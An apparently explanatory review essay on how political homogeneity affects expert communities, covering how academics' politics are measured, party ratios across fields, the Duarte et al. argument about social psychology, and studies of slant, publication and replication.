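# Evidence on how political homogeneity affects expert communities

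## What political homogeneity is and what it is said to do

A community is politically homogeneous when nearly all its members are on the same side of the main political divide, which in the United States is between Democrats and Republicans. Most of the debate concerns expert communities, such as economists, epidemiologists and law professors, whose members review, hire and cite one another and whose trained judgment outsiders rely on. American professors are the standard example. In *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi (2026) trace the documented leftward lean of professors back to the middle of the twentieth century. Their review covers 24 studies and comes from Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes a wider range of opinion in universities.

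Critics say that a politically one-sided community does worse work, the public believes it less, and politicians from the other party ignore it. Defenders reply that training, peer review and open criticism keep scholars' politics out of their results. The same dispute now extends to newer communities, including the researchers, advocates and funders who work on public policy to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

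Political homogeneity means that members of a community share similar politics, while politicisation is visible political behaviour by an institution or its members, such as a scientific journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate. Either can occur without the other. An endorsement would be politicisation even if the editors' own votes split evenly, and a department of Democrats can go for decades without publishing anything partisan.

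Experts can also resemble one another in ways other than party. They may have trained at the same few schools, depend on the same funders or come from the same class. Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi cite research in which professors were 12 to 25 times as likely as the general population to have a parent with a PhD. Any of these similarities can produce a blind spot, meaning a question, explanation or error that a community misses because nobody in it is inclined to look. Viewpoint diversity is a broader term for variety in beliefs about contested questions, and a party label is a rough guide to it. A 2025 survey by Brandeis University's Cohen Center for Modern Jewish Studies reached more than 2,200 professors at research universities. Most called themselves liberal, but they held a wide range of views on controversial political issues.

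### Three ways of counting

The commonest sources for a community's politics are voter registration, campaign donations and surveys. Each can mislead, and in different directions.

Voter registration records cover nearly everyone who votes and don't depend on people agreeing to answer a questionnaire. Langbert, Quain and Klein looked up 7,243 professors at 40 leading universities for *Faculty Voter Registration in Economics, History, Journalism, Law, and Psychology* (2016). Only about 30 states release registration by party, so some universities are excluded entirely, including Chicago, Rice and Notre Dame, according to the Washington Post's *Study finds pervasive liberalism at U.S. universities* (2016). Foreign professors cannot register, and matching names is error-prone. The 2016 study classed 29.7% of its sample as unregistered, but in 15.7% of those cases the problem was that other voters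 had the same name, according to Langbert's *Homogenous* (2018).

Party registration appears to understate how far professors lean Democratic. In *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), two psychologists who think the bias problem is serious, cite a count of over 12,000 professors. Among the registered Republicans in that count, 6.0% had given money to Democratic candidates and 1.3% to Republican ones.

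Donations allow a finer scale. The political scientist Adam Bonica devised a score that places donors by the candidates they support, so someone who gives to a moderate Republican is placed to the left of someone who gives only to conservative ones. David Primo applied it to 55 universities in a 2026 study commissioned by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation. The average faculty donor scored −1.02, where negative numbers are liberal and Senator Bernie Sanders scores −1.14. But only a little over a quarter of the professors had a score. Donation data mislead when donors are taken to represent all faculty, as in the Washington Examiner's headline *College faculty are 'only slightly less left-leaning' than Bernie Sanders* (2026).

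Political donors in the workforce at large are older, whiter and wealthier than average, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. Among faculty at state universities, Democrats are also more likely to donate than Republicans, by 40% to 27%, according to *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026). Primo responds to this sort of objection by arguing that if conservatives hide their donations for fear of colleagues, the fear is itself a sign of an unhealthy market in ideas. He may be right, but that would be evidence about the climate in universities, and a count based on donations would still include too few conservatives. The choice of measure matters outside universities too. In *VRscores*, Kagan, Frake and Hurst compared registration-based and donation-based scores for American employers and found a correlation of only 0.51.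 The two methods disagreed on whether an organisation leaned Democratic or Republican in one case out of five.

Surveys let people describe their own politics, and they can include moderates and non-citizens whom the other methods miss. But few people reply. Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi list response rates of 5.6%, 7% and 10.5% for three recent faculty surveys. In an older, well-regarded study, follow-up interviews found that people who had not replied were slightly more conservative than those who had. A boycott can skew the result the other way. The only survey in the review with more conservatives than liberals (25.1% against 15.7%) was ordered by Florida's legislature, and the faculty union had told its members to ignore it. Respondents also differ in what they mean by "liberal" or "moderate".

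Whatever data they use, researchers usually report political homogeneity as a ratio of Democrats to Republicans, which depends on whom they leave out. Langbert and colleagues found 3,623 Democrats and 314 Republicans, or 11.5 to 1. But of all the professors they looked up, half were Democrats, about 4% were Republicans and some 46% were neither or could not be matched. Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi argue that leaving out this middle group makes universities look more polarised than they are. Their point is fair, but non-partisan faculty do not appear to be hidden conservatives. In the data of Baum and colleagues, those who donate average −0.75 on Bonica's scale, much closer to Democratic faculty (−0.89) than to Republican faculty (−0.17).

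How lopsided a profession appears depends on whether it is compared with the whole public, voters in its own state, or other people with degrees. Baum and colleagues report that the Democratic share of faculty exceeds the Democratic share of the state's registered voters by 5.1 percentage points on average, and by 6.3 points when they restrict the comparison to people with a college education. Those gaps look oddly small, which seems to be partly because their 41% Democratic share counts unregistered professors in the total, while the state figure covers only registered voters. Among registered faculty the Democratic share is 57%, which would put the first gap nearer 21 points.

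Some scholars object to judging academic fields by how closely their members' party affiliations match the public's. In Contexts' *A Closer Look at Ideology and Truth on Campus*, the sociologist Michael Briscoe notes that 40% of Americans believe God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, and asks whether biology departments should match that. He adds that the Democrats would count as a centrist party in most of Europe, and that the Republican Party has moved. He also says that environmental sociologists, whose field would look uniform by party, argue fiercely over whether economic growth cures or causes environmental harm, and that some defend the view that free markets will adapt. His argument is good against any demand for proportional representation, but less reassuring about whether conservative views are heard, because debate over growth does not guarantee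 that other conservative objections get a hearing.

### The balance in several fields

People still quote the 2016 count more or less as if it were current. Langbert and colleagues later reported in a correction that they had left out two Florida universities, and that adding them left the overall ratio at 11.5 to 1. The right-hand column below is calculated from their ratios.

| Field, 40 leading universities, 2016 | Democrats per Republican | Republican share of the two parties' registrants |
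|---|---|---|
| Economics | 4.5 | 18% |
| Law | 8.6 | 10% |
| Psychology | 17.4 | 5% |
| Journalism and communications | 20.0 | 5% |
| History | 33.5 | 3% |

The most recent large count is from Baum and colleagues (July 2026), who matched salary records at 33 state flagships (the leading public university in each state) with voter files. In states without party registration, they used the primary a person had voted in. At the average flagship, 41% of faculty are Democrats, 12% Republicans, 18% non-partisan and 29% unregistered. The share of Democrats ranges from 35% in engineering to 63% in history. Republicans make up at most 15% of any field, and they outnumber Democrats at only one of the universities, Wyoming.

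That is roughly 3.4 Democrats per Republican, compared with 11.5 in 2016. The two figures come from different populations, so the difference is not evidence of a shift to the right. The earlier study covered tenure-track professors in five fields at prestigious universities, while the later one also included lecturers and engineers and was limited to public institutions. Following one population is a better way to measure change over time. *Politics of the professoriate* (Chin, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) did this with the whole faculty of one state's public system. Over about a decade, professors there left the Democratic Party at much higher rates than voters in the state's most educated zip codes, though they remained more Democratic than those voters.

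Elite samples give the most extreme ratios, which often depend on very few people. The Buckley Institute's *2025 Faculty Political Diversity Report* (2025) gives a ratio of 78 Democrats to 1 Republican for Yale's management school. It counted 101 professors there, only one of them a Republican, so hiring one more Republican would halve the ratio. In the flagship data, business is among the fields with the most Republicans.

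Right-leaning professions are harder to find. Deseret News (2025) reports an analysis of 24.5 million American workers in which registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats in only three industries: construction, extraction and Christian organisations. Police officers lean right compared with the civilians around them. Ba, Ge and colleagues, in *Political diversity in U.S. police agencies* (2025), matched the rosters of 99 of the 100 largest local agencies with voter files. About 32% of officers were Republican, compared with 14% of voting-age civilians in the same places, according to PsyPost's *Police forces lean Republican, but partisan politics don't greatly influence officer actions*. Chicago's force is heavily Democratic, but the officers in every district are more Republican than the residents they police. None of this is homogeneity in the strict sense, and police forces do not publish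 research. These cases are still relevant because an argument against left-wing dominance ought to apply to right-wing dominance too. Hess, a severe critic of progressive universities, accepts this in *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?* and calls any monolithic culture, "left or right", vulnerable to slant.

### Three claimed effects

One-sided communities are said to lower the quality of research by leaving blind spots and by producing slant, a tendency of published questions, wording or findings to favour one political side. Honeycutt and Jussim give the reasoning most clearly. They argue that scientists' personal biases need not matter if the field contains plenty of people with other politics to check the work, if the topic is apolitical, or if the norms and practices of science reliably weed out bad claims. They think the first and last of these safeguards have failed in much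 of social science. As evidence that the norms have failed, they cite many examples of flawed work that peer reviewers let through, most of it unrelated to politics. These examples show that peer review misses flaws, but not that the missed flaws favour one political side. Testing that requires examining the work itself, for instance by giving researchers of different politics the same question and data, or by scoring mixed and one-sided groups against a standard fixed in advance.

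Blind spots are harder to test because unwritten papers can't be counted. Primo offers a suggestive case from finance. Papers doubting that environmental and social policies pay off for firms were almost absent from the top journals until a public backlash against such policies in 2021, and then they began to appear. He concedes that the cause is difficult to prove.

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source, whether or not the source is right. Evidence about it has to come from audiences, ideally from experiments in which people read the same material and only the political information about its source varies. Polls showing a fall in trust are poor evidence that a community's political composition affects its credibility. Briscoe cites figures in which the share of Republicans who thought colleges good for the country fell from 54% in 2015 to 36% in 2017, and the makeup of the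 faculty can hardly have changed that much in two years. Honeycutt and Jussim also report that Americans, including those on the right, underestimate how far left the faculty leans, and people cannot react to a ratio they don't know. They may well react to an endorsement or an open letter, but studies of such reactions measure the effect of politicisation, not of homogeneity.

Policy uptake is the use of research or advice by lawmakers, officials and think tanks. Researchers often measure it by citations. Republicans may cite a field less than Democrats do because they distrust its members, dislike its conclusions, legislate on other subjects, or have never met anyone who works in it. To attribute the gap to the field's politics, a researcher would need to compare work of similar quality on similar topics from sources with different reputations.

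Each of the three effects can occur without the others. For example, the public might distrust a field whose conclusions are correct, or widely trust one whose conclusions are slanted. Briscoe grants that scholars would win more trust if they echoed the public's ideologies, but he says that doing so is not their job.

### Why a lopsided ratio proves none of them

A political imbalance in a field can have several causes. Conservatives may face discrimination in hiring, or they may prefer other careers (self-selection). Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi say that asymmetry alone is not a sign of bias in the pipeline. Many subjects also have no political content that bias could affect. Honeycutt and Jussim themselves give examples such as the neuroscience of smell and computational models of shape perception.

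People's politics may also not show up in their work, even when the subject is political. Ba and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican officers in Chicago and Houston who worked in similar places, at similar times and on similar tasks. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found few detectable differences in stops, arrests or use of force. The one clear difference was unexpected, with white Democrats in Chicago making more arrests for violent crime than white Republicans. An earlier study of Florida's highway patrol did find a partisan difference in searches of motorists, but Ba and colleagues think it is open to selection bias because it relied on stops the officers had chosen to make.

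Teaching gives a similar result. At one flagship university, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course from instructors of different parties. Taking about three more courses with Democrats had no detectable effect on a student's later party, and the estimates exclude a rise of more than 0.46 percentage points in the chance of becoming a Democrat. Neither finding carries over directly to research, where scholars choose their own questions and have far more room for judgment than a patrol officer or the teacher of an introductory course. But both show that when nearly everyone in a group votes one way, that does not by itself mean their work is slanted.

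### A worked example: who reviews the paper?

Composition could still matter by a very simple route, which is the chance that anyone with a different outlook reads a paper before it appears. Suppose that a share p of a field dissents from the majority on some political question, and that an editor picks n reviewers at random. Each reviewer belongs to the majority with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one dissenter is therefore

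1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of dissenters (p) | 3 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17% | 52% |
| 25% | 58% | 97% |

In a 2012 survey of social and personality psychologists, 6% of respondents were conservative. Honeycutt and Jussim suppose that mutual checking begins to fail when the minority's share is near 25%, or a ratio of three to one. They call this a "speculative guess" and add that the threshold might be 15% or 35%, or vary by field and topic. The chance that a paper has at least one dissenting reviewer rises smoothly with the minority's share, with no jump at 25%. When that share is small, the chance depends heavily on the number of reviewers. At 6%, five in six papers with three reviewers would have no dissenter among them, and it would take twelve reviewers to bring the odds to about even.

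In practice, editors choose reviewers by specialism, so dissenters who cluster in one part of a field will rarely review papers from the others. The formula also ignores that a reviewer from the majority may catch the error on purely technical grounds. Dissenters who do review a paper may also keep quiet. In FIRE's *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), 40% of professors worried about damage to their reputation because someone might misunderstand them, and 23% worried about losing their job for the same reason. Anonymous reviewers have less to fear. But if dissenters make up 25% of a field and only half of them would raise their objection, the effective share is 12.5%, and the chance that at least one of three reviewers speaks up falls from 58% to 33%.

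## Social psychology: the argument that a one-sided field makes avoidable errors

The 6% in that calculation comes from social psychology, the study of how people perceive, judge and influence one another. Social psychologists research prejudice, inequality and political belief, so their politics can affect their work more than a chemist's could. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), by Duarte, Crawford and four colleagues, makes the best-known case that the field's one-sidedness leads it into error. The six authors, none of whom identifies as conservative, include Jonathan Haidt, Philip Tetlock and Lee Jussim. Jussim later guessed at the 25% threshold in his paper with Honeycutt.

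"Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science" (Duarte et al., 2015) makes four claims: academic psychology has lost nearly all its political diversity in about fifty years; this can make research in social psychology less valid; more diversity would improve the research; and conservatives are scarce because of self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination. Duarte and his colleagues see no threat to the validity of studies in many and perhaps most areas of the field. They are concerned about research on subjects such as race, gender, inequality and the environment, and on conservatives themselves. Even there, they don't suggest that most studies are wrong. They worry that researchers as a group will fail to reach the truth when hardly anyone frames the question differently.

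### How far the field has moved

In the 1920s, psychology professors were as likely to report voting Republican as Democratic in presidential elections. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than 11 to 1. In *It's finally out*, Haidt (2015) places most of the change after 1990, with a ratio of 4 to 1 or less before then and about 12 to 1 afterwards. But the graph he relies on has no data between a survey published in 1965 and another from 1999, so it shows that psychology moved a long way left in those decades but not when.

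The older figures also record party affiliation or remembered votes. Many Republicans were liberal then and many Democrats were conservative, so a psychologist who voted for Eisenhower may not have been conservative. Two other psychologists, Binning and Sears, doubt that the part of social psychology that deals with political issues ever shifted greatly. They say it has defined social problems from a liberal perspective since at least the 1930s.

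Evidence on the politics of social psychologists in particular is recent. At a conference in 2011, Haidt asked an audience of about 1,000 to raise their hands according to their politics, and three identified as conservative. For *Political diversity in social and personality psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) then invited all 1,939 people on the mailing list of the field's main professional society to take two anonymous surveys, six months apart; 508 answered the first and 292 the second. In the second, 85% called themselves liberal overall, 9% moderate and 6% conservative.

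The field looks less uniform when respondents are asked about specific issues. In the first survey, 3.9% were conservative on social issues, but 10.3% were on foreign policy and 17.9% on economics. Respondents thought their colleagues were further left on economics and foreign policy than they were. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a paper sent to three randomly chosen reviewers would have a 45% chance of reaching at least one economic conservative, but only an 11% chance of reaching a social conservative. So if one-sidedness causes errors, they should be more likely in research on gender or religion than in research on taxes.

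Duarte and colleagues add that the supply of future conservative faculty is shrinking, since 10% of the faculty in the second survey were conservative but only 2% of the graduate students and postdocs were. That 2% is about two people. Inbar and Lammers, who ran the survey, found no effect of academic position on political ideology.

### Three ways for politics to cause errors

Political values can get into a study through its measures. Duarte and colleagues' main example is a 2010 paper by Feygina and colleagues on the "denial of environmental realities". The researchers tested whether system justification, the motivation to defend the social order one lives in, explained this denial. They counted it as denial when, for example, participants disagreed that a major environmental catastrophe will come soon if things continue as they are, or agreed that the Earth has plenty of natural resources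 if people learn how to develop them.

Duarte and colleagues argue that the error is in the scale's name. "Soon", "major" and "plenty" are undefined, so there is no fact for anyone to deny. Someone who expects a catastrophe in two centuries would disagree with the first statement and score as a denier. The researchers took their questions from earlier papers, which had described them as measures of attitudes or "primitive beliefs". The correlation may be sound, but it would then show that people who defend the existing order hold less environmentalist attitudes, which is a much less interesting finding. The critics suggest measuring denial by showing people time-lapse footage of the sea rising over an island and asking whether the sea level rose.

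They also recommend a "turnabout test", in which a researcher imagines the same study with the politics reversed. For example, most social psychologists would presumably object to a paper that scored doubts about free markets as "denial of the benefits of capitalism". It's a good test, and liberals can apply it as well as anyone.

A one-sided field may also leave its own claims untested. Duarte and colleagues say social psychologists had been calling stereotypes inaccurate since the 1930s without checking. Rigorous work on the question began with a 1978 study by Clark McCauley, one of the field's very few open conservatives, and a colleague. Researchers ask people to estimate, for example, the share of a group that drops out of high school, and compare the answers with the true figure. According to Duarte and colleagues, dozens of later studies have made stereotype accuracy one of the most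 robust effects in social psychology. Alice Eagly, a social psychologist who favours more political diversity, replied that Duarte and colleagues misrepresent what the field understood about stereotype accuracy.

Research on prejudice had a similar gap in the groups it studied. Studies usually asked how people felt about low-status and often left-leaning groups, such as African Americans and communists, and found conservatives more prejudiced. When researchers added right-leaning groups, such as religious Christians, they found liberals prejudiced against those groups. One of the researchers who widened the list, John Chambers, is a libertarian, and the authors think his politics contributed to that decision.

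The last risk is that researchers who dislike conservatives will misdescribe them. In a 1996 study, Bob Altemeyer asked people about compulsory Christian prayer in American public schools and compulsory Muslim prayer in public schools in Arab countries. He compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale on which social conservatives tend to score high. High scorers favoured the Christian prayer, while low scorers opposed both. Altemeyer concluded that the high scorers were hypocritical and the low scorers fair-minded.

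Jarret Crawford, one of the six authors, noted that people who object to any compulsory prayer will reject both versions, so their answers can't show which religion they would favour. In 2012 he repeated the comparison with voluntary prayer. High scorers still preferred the Christian version, but low scorers now preferred the Muslim one. In another of his scenarios, low scorers punished a general more harshly for publicly criticising President Obama than for criticising President Bush, while high scorers punished both equally. Altemeyer's data may have been accurate, but he drew a conclusion about character from a question that gave only high scorers a reason to show bias.

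This is the most convincing of the four examples because Crawford changed the suspect detail and got a different result. But it is awkward for the larger argument because Crawford describes himself as a liberal. Duarte and colleagues accept that liberals can do fair work on charged topics, but claim that the field would correct long-standing errors sooner if it had more non-liberals. That is plausible, given that correction took 16 years for Altemeyer's study and more than 40 for stereotypes.

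Critics chose all of these cases. The cases show how political values can produce an error, but not how common such errors are or whether errors that flatter conservatives are rarer. Answering those questions requires a sample of studies chosen without regard to their politics.

The sociologist Jesse Smith has extended the argument to the social sciences in general. In *Toward a Conservative Social Science* (2025), he compares the extensive literature on racial inequality with the little attention researchers have given to how military service forms and integrates people. He adds in *Paradigmatic Progressivism* that distortions of this kind "all occur in the same direction". If he is right, reading more papers won't average them out. *Beyond conflict*, a 2025 article in Theory and Society, attributes sociology's weakness in explaining social progress partly to ideology. That is a little surprising,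 since Duarte and colleagues expect a liberal field to favour research that fits a story of progress from oppression towards equality. But the story also says that much oppression remains, so it is consistent with researchers either favouring or neglecting the study of progress, and isn't much help in predicting where the blind spots will be.

### Why so few conservatives enter the field

Duarte and colleagues consider five explanations for the shortage of conservatives in the field and reject two. One is that conservatives are less able. Social conservatism goes with lower scores on tests of verbal ability, but economic conservatism goes with higher ones, and neither is consistently related to mathematical ability. The other is that education makes people liberal. Studies that followed tens of thousands of students for years found that they moved towards the politics of their fellow students,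 whether liberal or conservative.

Self-selection has much more support. Liberals start college more interested in doing a doctorate, less concerned with making money and more concerned with writing original work. They also score higher on openness to experience, a trait that draws people to academic careers. (One commentator, Evan Charney, objects that the usual measure of openness has liberal values built into it, which would make it another case of the first risk.) Once a profession has a political reputation, people on the other side feel they wouldn't fit in, and the imbalance grows. The sociologist Neil Gross thinks this is the main reason professors have become more liberal.

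The authors concede that self-selection could, in theory, account for the whole imbalance. But they complain that social scientists readily accept this explanation for their own field and reject it when a technology company uses it to explain why it employs few women. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't establish how much of the imbalance is due to discrimination. Haidt calls self-selection "a big part of the explanation" and expects the field would still lean left if nobody discriminated.

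The evidence for a hostile climate comes mainly from Inbar and Lammers's second survey. In it, 14 of 17 conservatives and 18 of 25 moderates felt at least somewhat that the field was hostile to their political beliefs, compared with 7% of liberals. (Duarte and colleagues report 266 liberals, which is impossible because the survey had 292 respondents, including the 42 conservatives and moderates, but the percentage hardly changes.) Seventeen is a small sample, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. Still, the result for moderates suggests that the discomfort extends beyond a few conservatives.

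The survey also asked respondents whether they would discriminate, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("somewhat") to 7 ("very much"). The table gives the share who chose 4 or above.

| Decision | All respondents, about themselves | Liberals only, about themselves | All respondents, about their colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper with a conservative perspective | 18.6% | 21% | 34.2% |
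| Reviewing a grant application with a conservative perspective | 23.8% | 27% | 36.9% |
| Inviting a conservative colleague to a symposium | 14.0% | 15% | 29.6% |
| Choosing the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% | 43% | 44.1% |

Duarte and colleagues also report that 82% of liberals admitted to at least a little bias in hiring. That figure includes everyone who chose anything other than "not at all", even those who circled a 2. The 43% figure is a better guide to serious willingness to discriminate, and it is still surprisingly high for a profession that studies discrimination.

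The questions about papers and grants have a weakness, because a reviewer might mark down work with any political perspective, and the survey had no questions about liberal work. Inbar and Lammers answer that a general dislike of politics in research shouldn't depend on the respondent's own politics, whereas more liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate, with a correlation of about 0.3 for papers and grants and 0.44 for hiring. The hiring question avoids this problem because it concerns a candidate's views, not the content of the work. But it covers only an exact tie between two candidates, which is rare, and people may not do what they say they would.

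Two older experiments observed reviewers' behaviour. In 1975 Abramowitz and colleagues asked research psychologists to review one of two versions of a manuscript, identical except that one found left-wing student activists mentally healthier than other students and the other found them less healthy. The more liberal reviewers thought the first version more publishable and its statistics more adequate, while the less liberal reviewers showed no such preference. A decade later Ceci and colleagues sent research proposals to 150 boards that vet studies on human subjects. The boards approved proposals to study discrimination against white men less often than otherwise identical ones about discrimination against minorities.

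Both experiments support the claim that reviewers judge methods by whether they like the conclusion. But by Haidt's dating, both took place before psychology became a monoculture, so a more balanced field didn't make individual reviewers fair. Balance would have to work by having people with different biases review the same paper. A contrary result comes from 2011, when Fosse and colleagues emailed the directors of graduate studies at 75 leading departments, posing as applicants who had worked on either Obama's or McCain's campaign. Replies to the McCain applicants were no slower or colder. Duarte and colleagues point out that the study was unpublished, left out psychology and mentioned the campaign only late in the email. Those are reasonable doubts, but none of the evidence on their side concerns real hiring decisions either.

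### Would more conservatives help?

Duarte and colleagues start their case for political diversity with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Intelligence doesn't protect people from it, since those with higher IQs think of more reasons for their own side of an argument but not for the other. Because nobody knows how to cure individuals of the bias, Duarte and colleagues want to mix people with different biases so that they catch one another's mistakes. They also cite experiments in which a dissenting minority made the majority think harder and the group decide better. *The Epistemic Benefits of Ideological Diversity* (2024), a philosophy paper, makes the same case about ideologically contested issues in general. It argues that diverse groups choose a more representative set of questions, come up with more possible answers and evaluate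 the evidence better.

The claim that conservatives would improve social psychology goes well beyond this. The authors cite a 1965 experiment in which pairs of people worked on problems such as how someone of average talent could become famous. Pairs of one liberal and one conservative found more creative solutions than politically matched pairs. But a creative answer isn't necessarily a true one, and two people solving a problem together cannot ignore each other as two camps of researchers can. The authors also recall how behaviourists once controlled psychology's jobs and journals and shut out colleagues who wanted to study thought. This example raises another doubt, because the dissenters who put that right differed from the majority about psychology, and how they voted is irrelevant to what happened.

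The journal published 33 commentaries alongside the article. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, summarises the authors' response to them and reports "complete agreement" that the lack of diversity sometimes harms the science. He then makes the weaker claim that no commentator denied that this lack can "in principle" distort the field's conclusions. Someone could accept that and still think the actual damage is slight.

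Hilbig and Moshagen argued that a majority of Democrats in the field is no evidence of a leftward bias, because American Democrats are moderates by global and historical standards. Briscoe has since repeated this point in Contexts. Crawford's summary contains no direct answer to them beyond the observation that almost all the commentators accepted that the field lacks political diversity. A better answer is that the original article's examples are particular mistakes, such as a mislabelled scale, which would be mistakes wherever one puts the political centre.

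Other commentators wanted different kinds of diversity. Binning and Sears thought ethnic and racial diversity was more urgent, and Motyl and Iyer asked for religious and methodological diversity as well. The authors replied that all of these matter, but that viewpoint diversity improves thinking more than demographic diversity does, and that the field encourages demographic diversity while discouraging political diversity. Their evidence for this ranking comes from organisational psychology, and their definition of viewpoint diversity includes differences in professional expertise. The benefits a company may get from having both engineers and accountants on a team don't show that a laboratory would benefit from having both Democrats and Republicans.

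Thomas Kessler and colleagues thought that better methods could prevent such errors without any change in who does the research. They proposed that psychologists state their theories more exactly and vary their test materials systematically. That would have caught two of the errors above, since Altemeyer relied on one kind of prayer and the prejudice researchers on one kind of target group, but it would not have caught the "denial" label. Duarte and colleagues agreed that psychologists may be able to police themselves, and described diversity as one safeguard among several. But as long as some researchers fail to police themselves, they said, a homogeneous field will tend to produce findings that suit the left.

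The same disagreement continues in sociology. *Criticism of Sociological Orthodoxy Needs to be Substantive*, a recent blog post, blames bad sociology on fragmented theory and weak empirical standards, and asks how changing who sits on committees would lead to better work. It presents the shared theory of economics as the kind of discipline sociology lacks. But economics is also less politically one-sided than most social sciences, so we can't tell from its example whether shared theory or political diversity makes the difference. Smith replies to the methodologists that rigour cannot settle what to study or how to word a question, and that researchers will fall back on their values. He seems right about the choice of topics, but good methods ought to count for more once a question has been chosen.

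The most damaging objection came from Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross, who said they had seen no evidence that social sciences with more politically diverse workforces generally produce better research. When critics called the proposal premature, the authors replied that nobody would demand such proof before hiring more women, and that large social interventions often rest on small-scale observations. The comparison with hiring women is weak because, by the authors' own account, the benefits of demographic diversity, such as making up for past discrimination, have little to do with the validity of science. They justify political diversity by saying it would improve the science, so they need evidence that it would.

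Peter Ditto and colleagues accepted half of the proposal. They noted that conservatives show partisan bias too, and that on both sides it often gets worse as people become more sophisticated. They expected that more non-liberals would broaden the questions psychologists ask and the data they collect, but probably wouldn't bring the field to the truth any faster. The examples fit this fairly well. McCauley and Chambers, the two non-liberals, raised questions that others had neglected, but a liberal found the flaw in Altemeyer's scenario.

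Dissenters can help the field only if they speak up, and Jim Everett pointed out that many of the authors' recommendations depend on conservatives revealing their politics, which benefits the field but can harm them. Inbar and Lammers therefore argued in their own commentary that tolerating the dissenters already in the field matters as much as recruiting new ones. By their figures, nearly one in five social psychologists is a dissenter on economic questions.

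## Social psychology: tests for slant, failed replication and self-censorship

Since the 2015 article, researchers have tried to measure how much politics distorts the field's work overall by analyzing large sets of abstracts and articles. They have also asked psychologists which beliefs they are reluctant to share.

### How conference abstracts describe conservatives

Viganola, Eitan and colleagues (2018), in *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics*, describe the largest test of how the field portrays the two political sides. They searched ten years of programmes (2003–2013) from the annual conference of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology for words such as "liberal", "Republican" and "political", and found 846 abstracts. Then 934 online workers judged whether each abstract was about politics, and the team kept the 306 that more than 60% of raters considered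 political.

Another 2,560 online workers then read the abstracts without titles or authors' names. Some rated how the research characterised conservatives and liberals, from 1 (extremely negatively) to 7 (extremely positively). Others rated how far it was an attempt to explain conservatism and liberalism. Each abstract was read about 160 times in all.

The raters found that the abstracts described conservatives more negatively than liberals (Cohen's d = 0.33), and that conservatism was more often the thing being explained than liberalism was (d = 0.21). Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and 0.2 is the conventional threshold for a small effect. Liberal and conservative raters saw the slant in the same direction, and conservatives if anything saw less of it, so oversensitivity among conservative raters can't explain the result.

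The team also asked 198 people, nearly all of them academics, to forecast these numbers. On average they predicted 0.45 for tone and 0.41 for explanation. They got the direction right but overestimated the first difference by about a third and predicted nearly twice the actual figure for the second. After seeing the real figures, they moderated their views about how biased the field is. They had volunteered through social media and mailing lists, so they may have cared more about the dispute than most academics do.

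It's harder to say how much of the difference in tone is bias. If conservatives score higher on some measure of prejudice, an accurate abstract will include that finding and raters will mark it as negative. Someone who reads only the abstract can't tell whether an unflattering description is loaded or accurate. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, concede that the pattern "may or may not reflect bias", although they are convinced that the field is biased. They consider the wording of particular findings better evidence. For example, psychologists have described conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat as a "negativity bias". As the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld pointed out, they could just as well have said that liberals have a "positivity bias".

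The difference in explanation may arise because people tend to explain whatever strikes them as unusual, which in a profession that is 85% liberal would be conservatism. This would slant the choice of questions even if every answer were correct.

The search terms also limit what the study can show. They would have missed papers on race, gender or inequality, the subjects that most worried Duarte and colleagues, if those papers never mentioned liberals, conservatives or politics.

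### Whether slant helps a paper get published

In the two older experiments, by Abramowitz and Ceci and their colleagues, reviewers and ethics boards treated otherwise identical work differently according to its politics. Viganola and colleagues studied real papers instead. They wrote to the researchers behind the 306 abstracts and learned whether 137 of them had been published; 64 had. Abstracts that were more critical of conservatives, or more focused on explaining them, were no more likely to be published. Nor did they appear in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

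That is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small. By a standard calculation, 137 cases give a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.24. For the 56 papers with a known impact factor, the correlation would have to be about 0.37 to give the same chance. The study could easily have missed a modest advantage for slanted work. Reviewers may well slightly favour findings they like, as Abramowitz and colleagues found, but this could be hard to detect because several reviewers and an editor judge each paper and the author can try another journal.

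A biased ethics board would be harder to detect this way, because a proposal it rejects leads to no study, conference abstract or article to compare with others.

### Do findings that please liberals fail more often?

In a replication, other researchers repeat a study with new participants to check the result. Honeycutt and Jussim put the success rate in psychology at around 50% for replications whose plans the researchers registered in advance. An opinion article in the New York Times suggested that liberal groupthink might be partly to blame for the failures. The reasoning is that if reviewers accept weak studies whose message they like, published liberal findings will be weaker on average than conservative ones and will fail to replicate more often.

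Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, an adversarial collaboration, which is a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. The team included Jarret Crawford, a co-author of the 2015 article. They registered their analysis in advance. Their sample was 194 psychology articles that other teams had already tried to replicate, with more than 1.3 million participants across the replications. Six doctoral students, chosen to include liberals, moderates and conservatives, rated the political slant of each original abstract. A larger online sample of Americans then did the same.

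*Has the liberal bias in psychology contributed to the replication crisis?* (Singal, 2019) gives examples of the ratings. Raters gave a liberal rating to a study in which white people who feared appearing racist distanced themselves from black people. They gave a conservative rating to a study in which students who had looked at erotic centrefolds found other nude photographs less attractive, and a moderate rating to one in which people burdened with secrets judged hills to be steeper.

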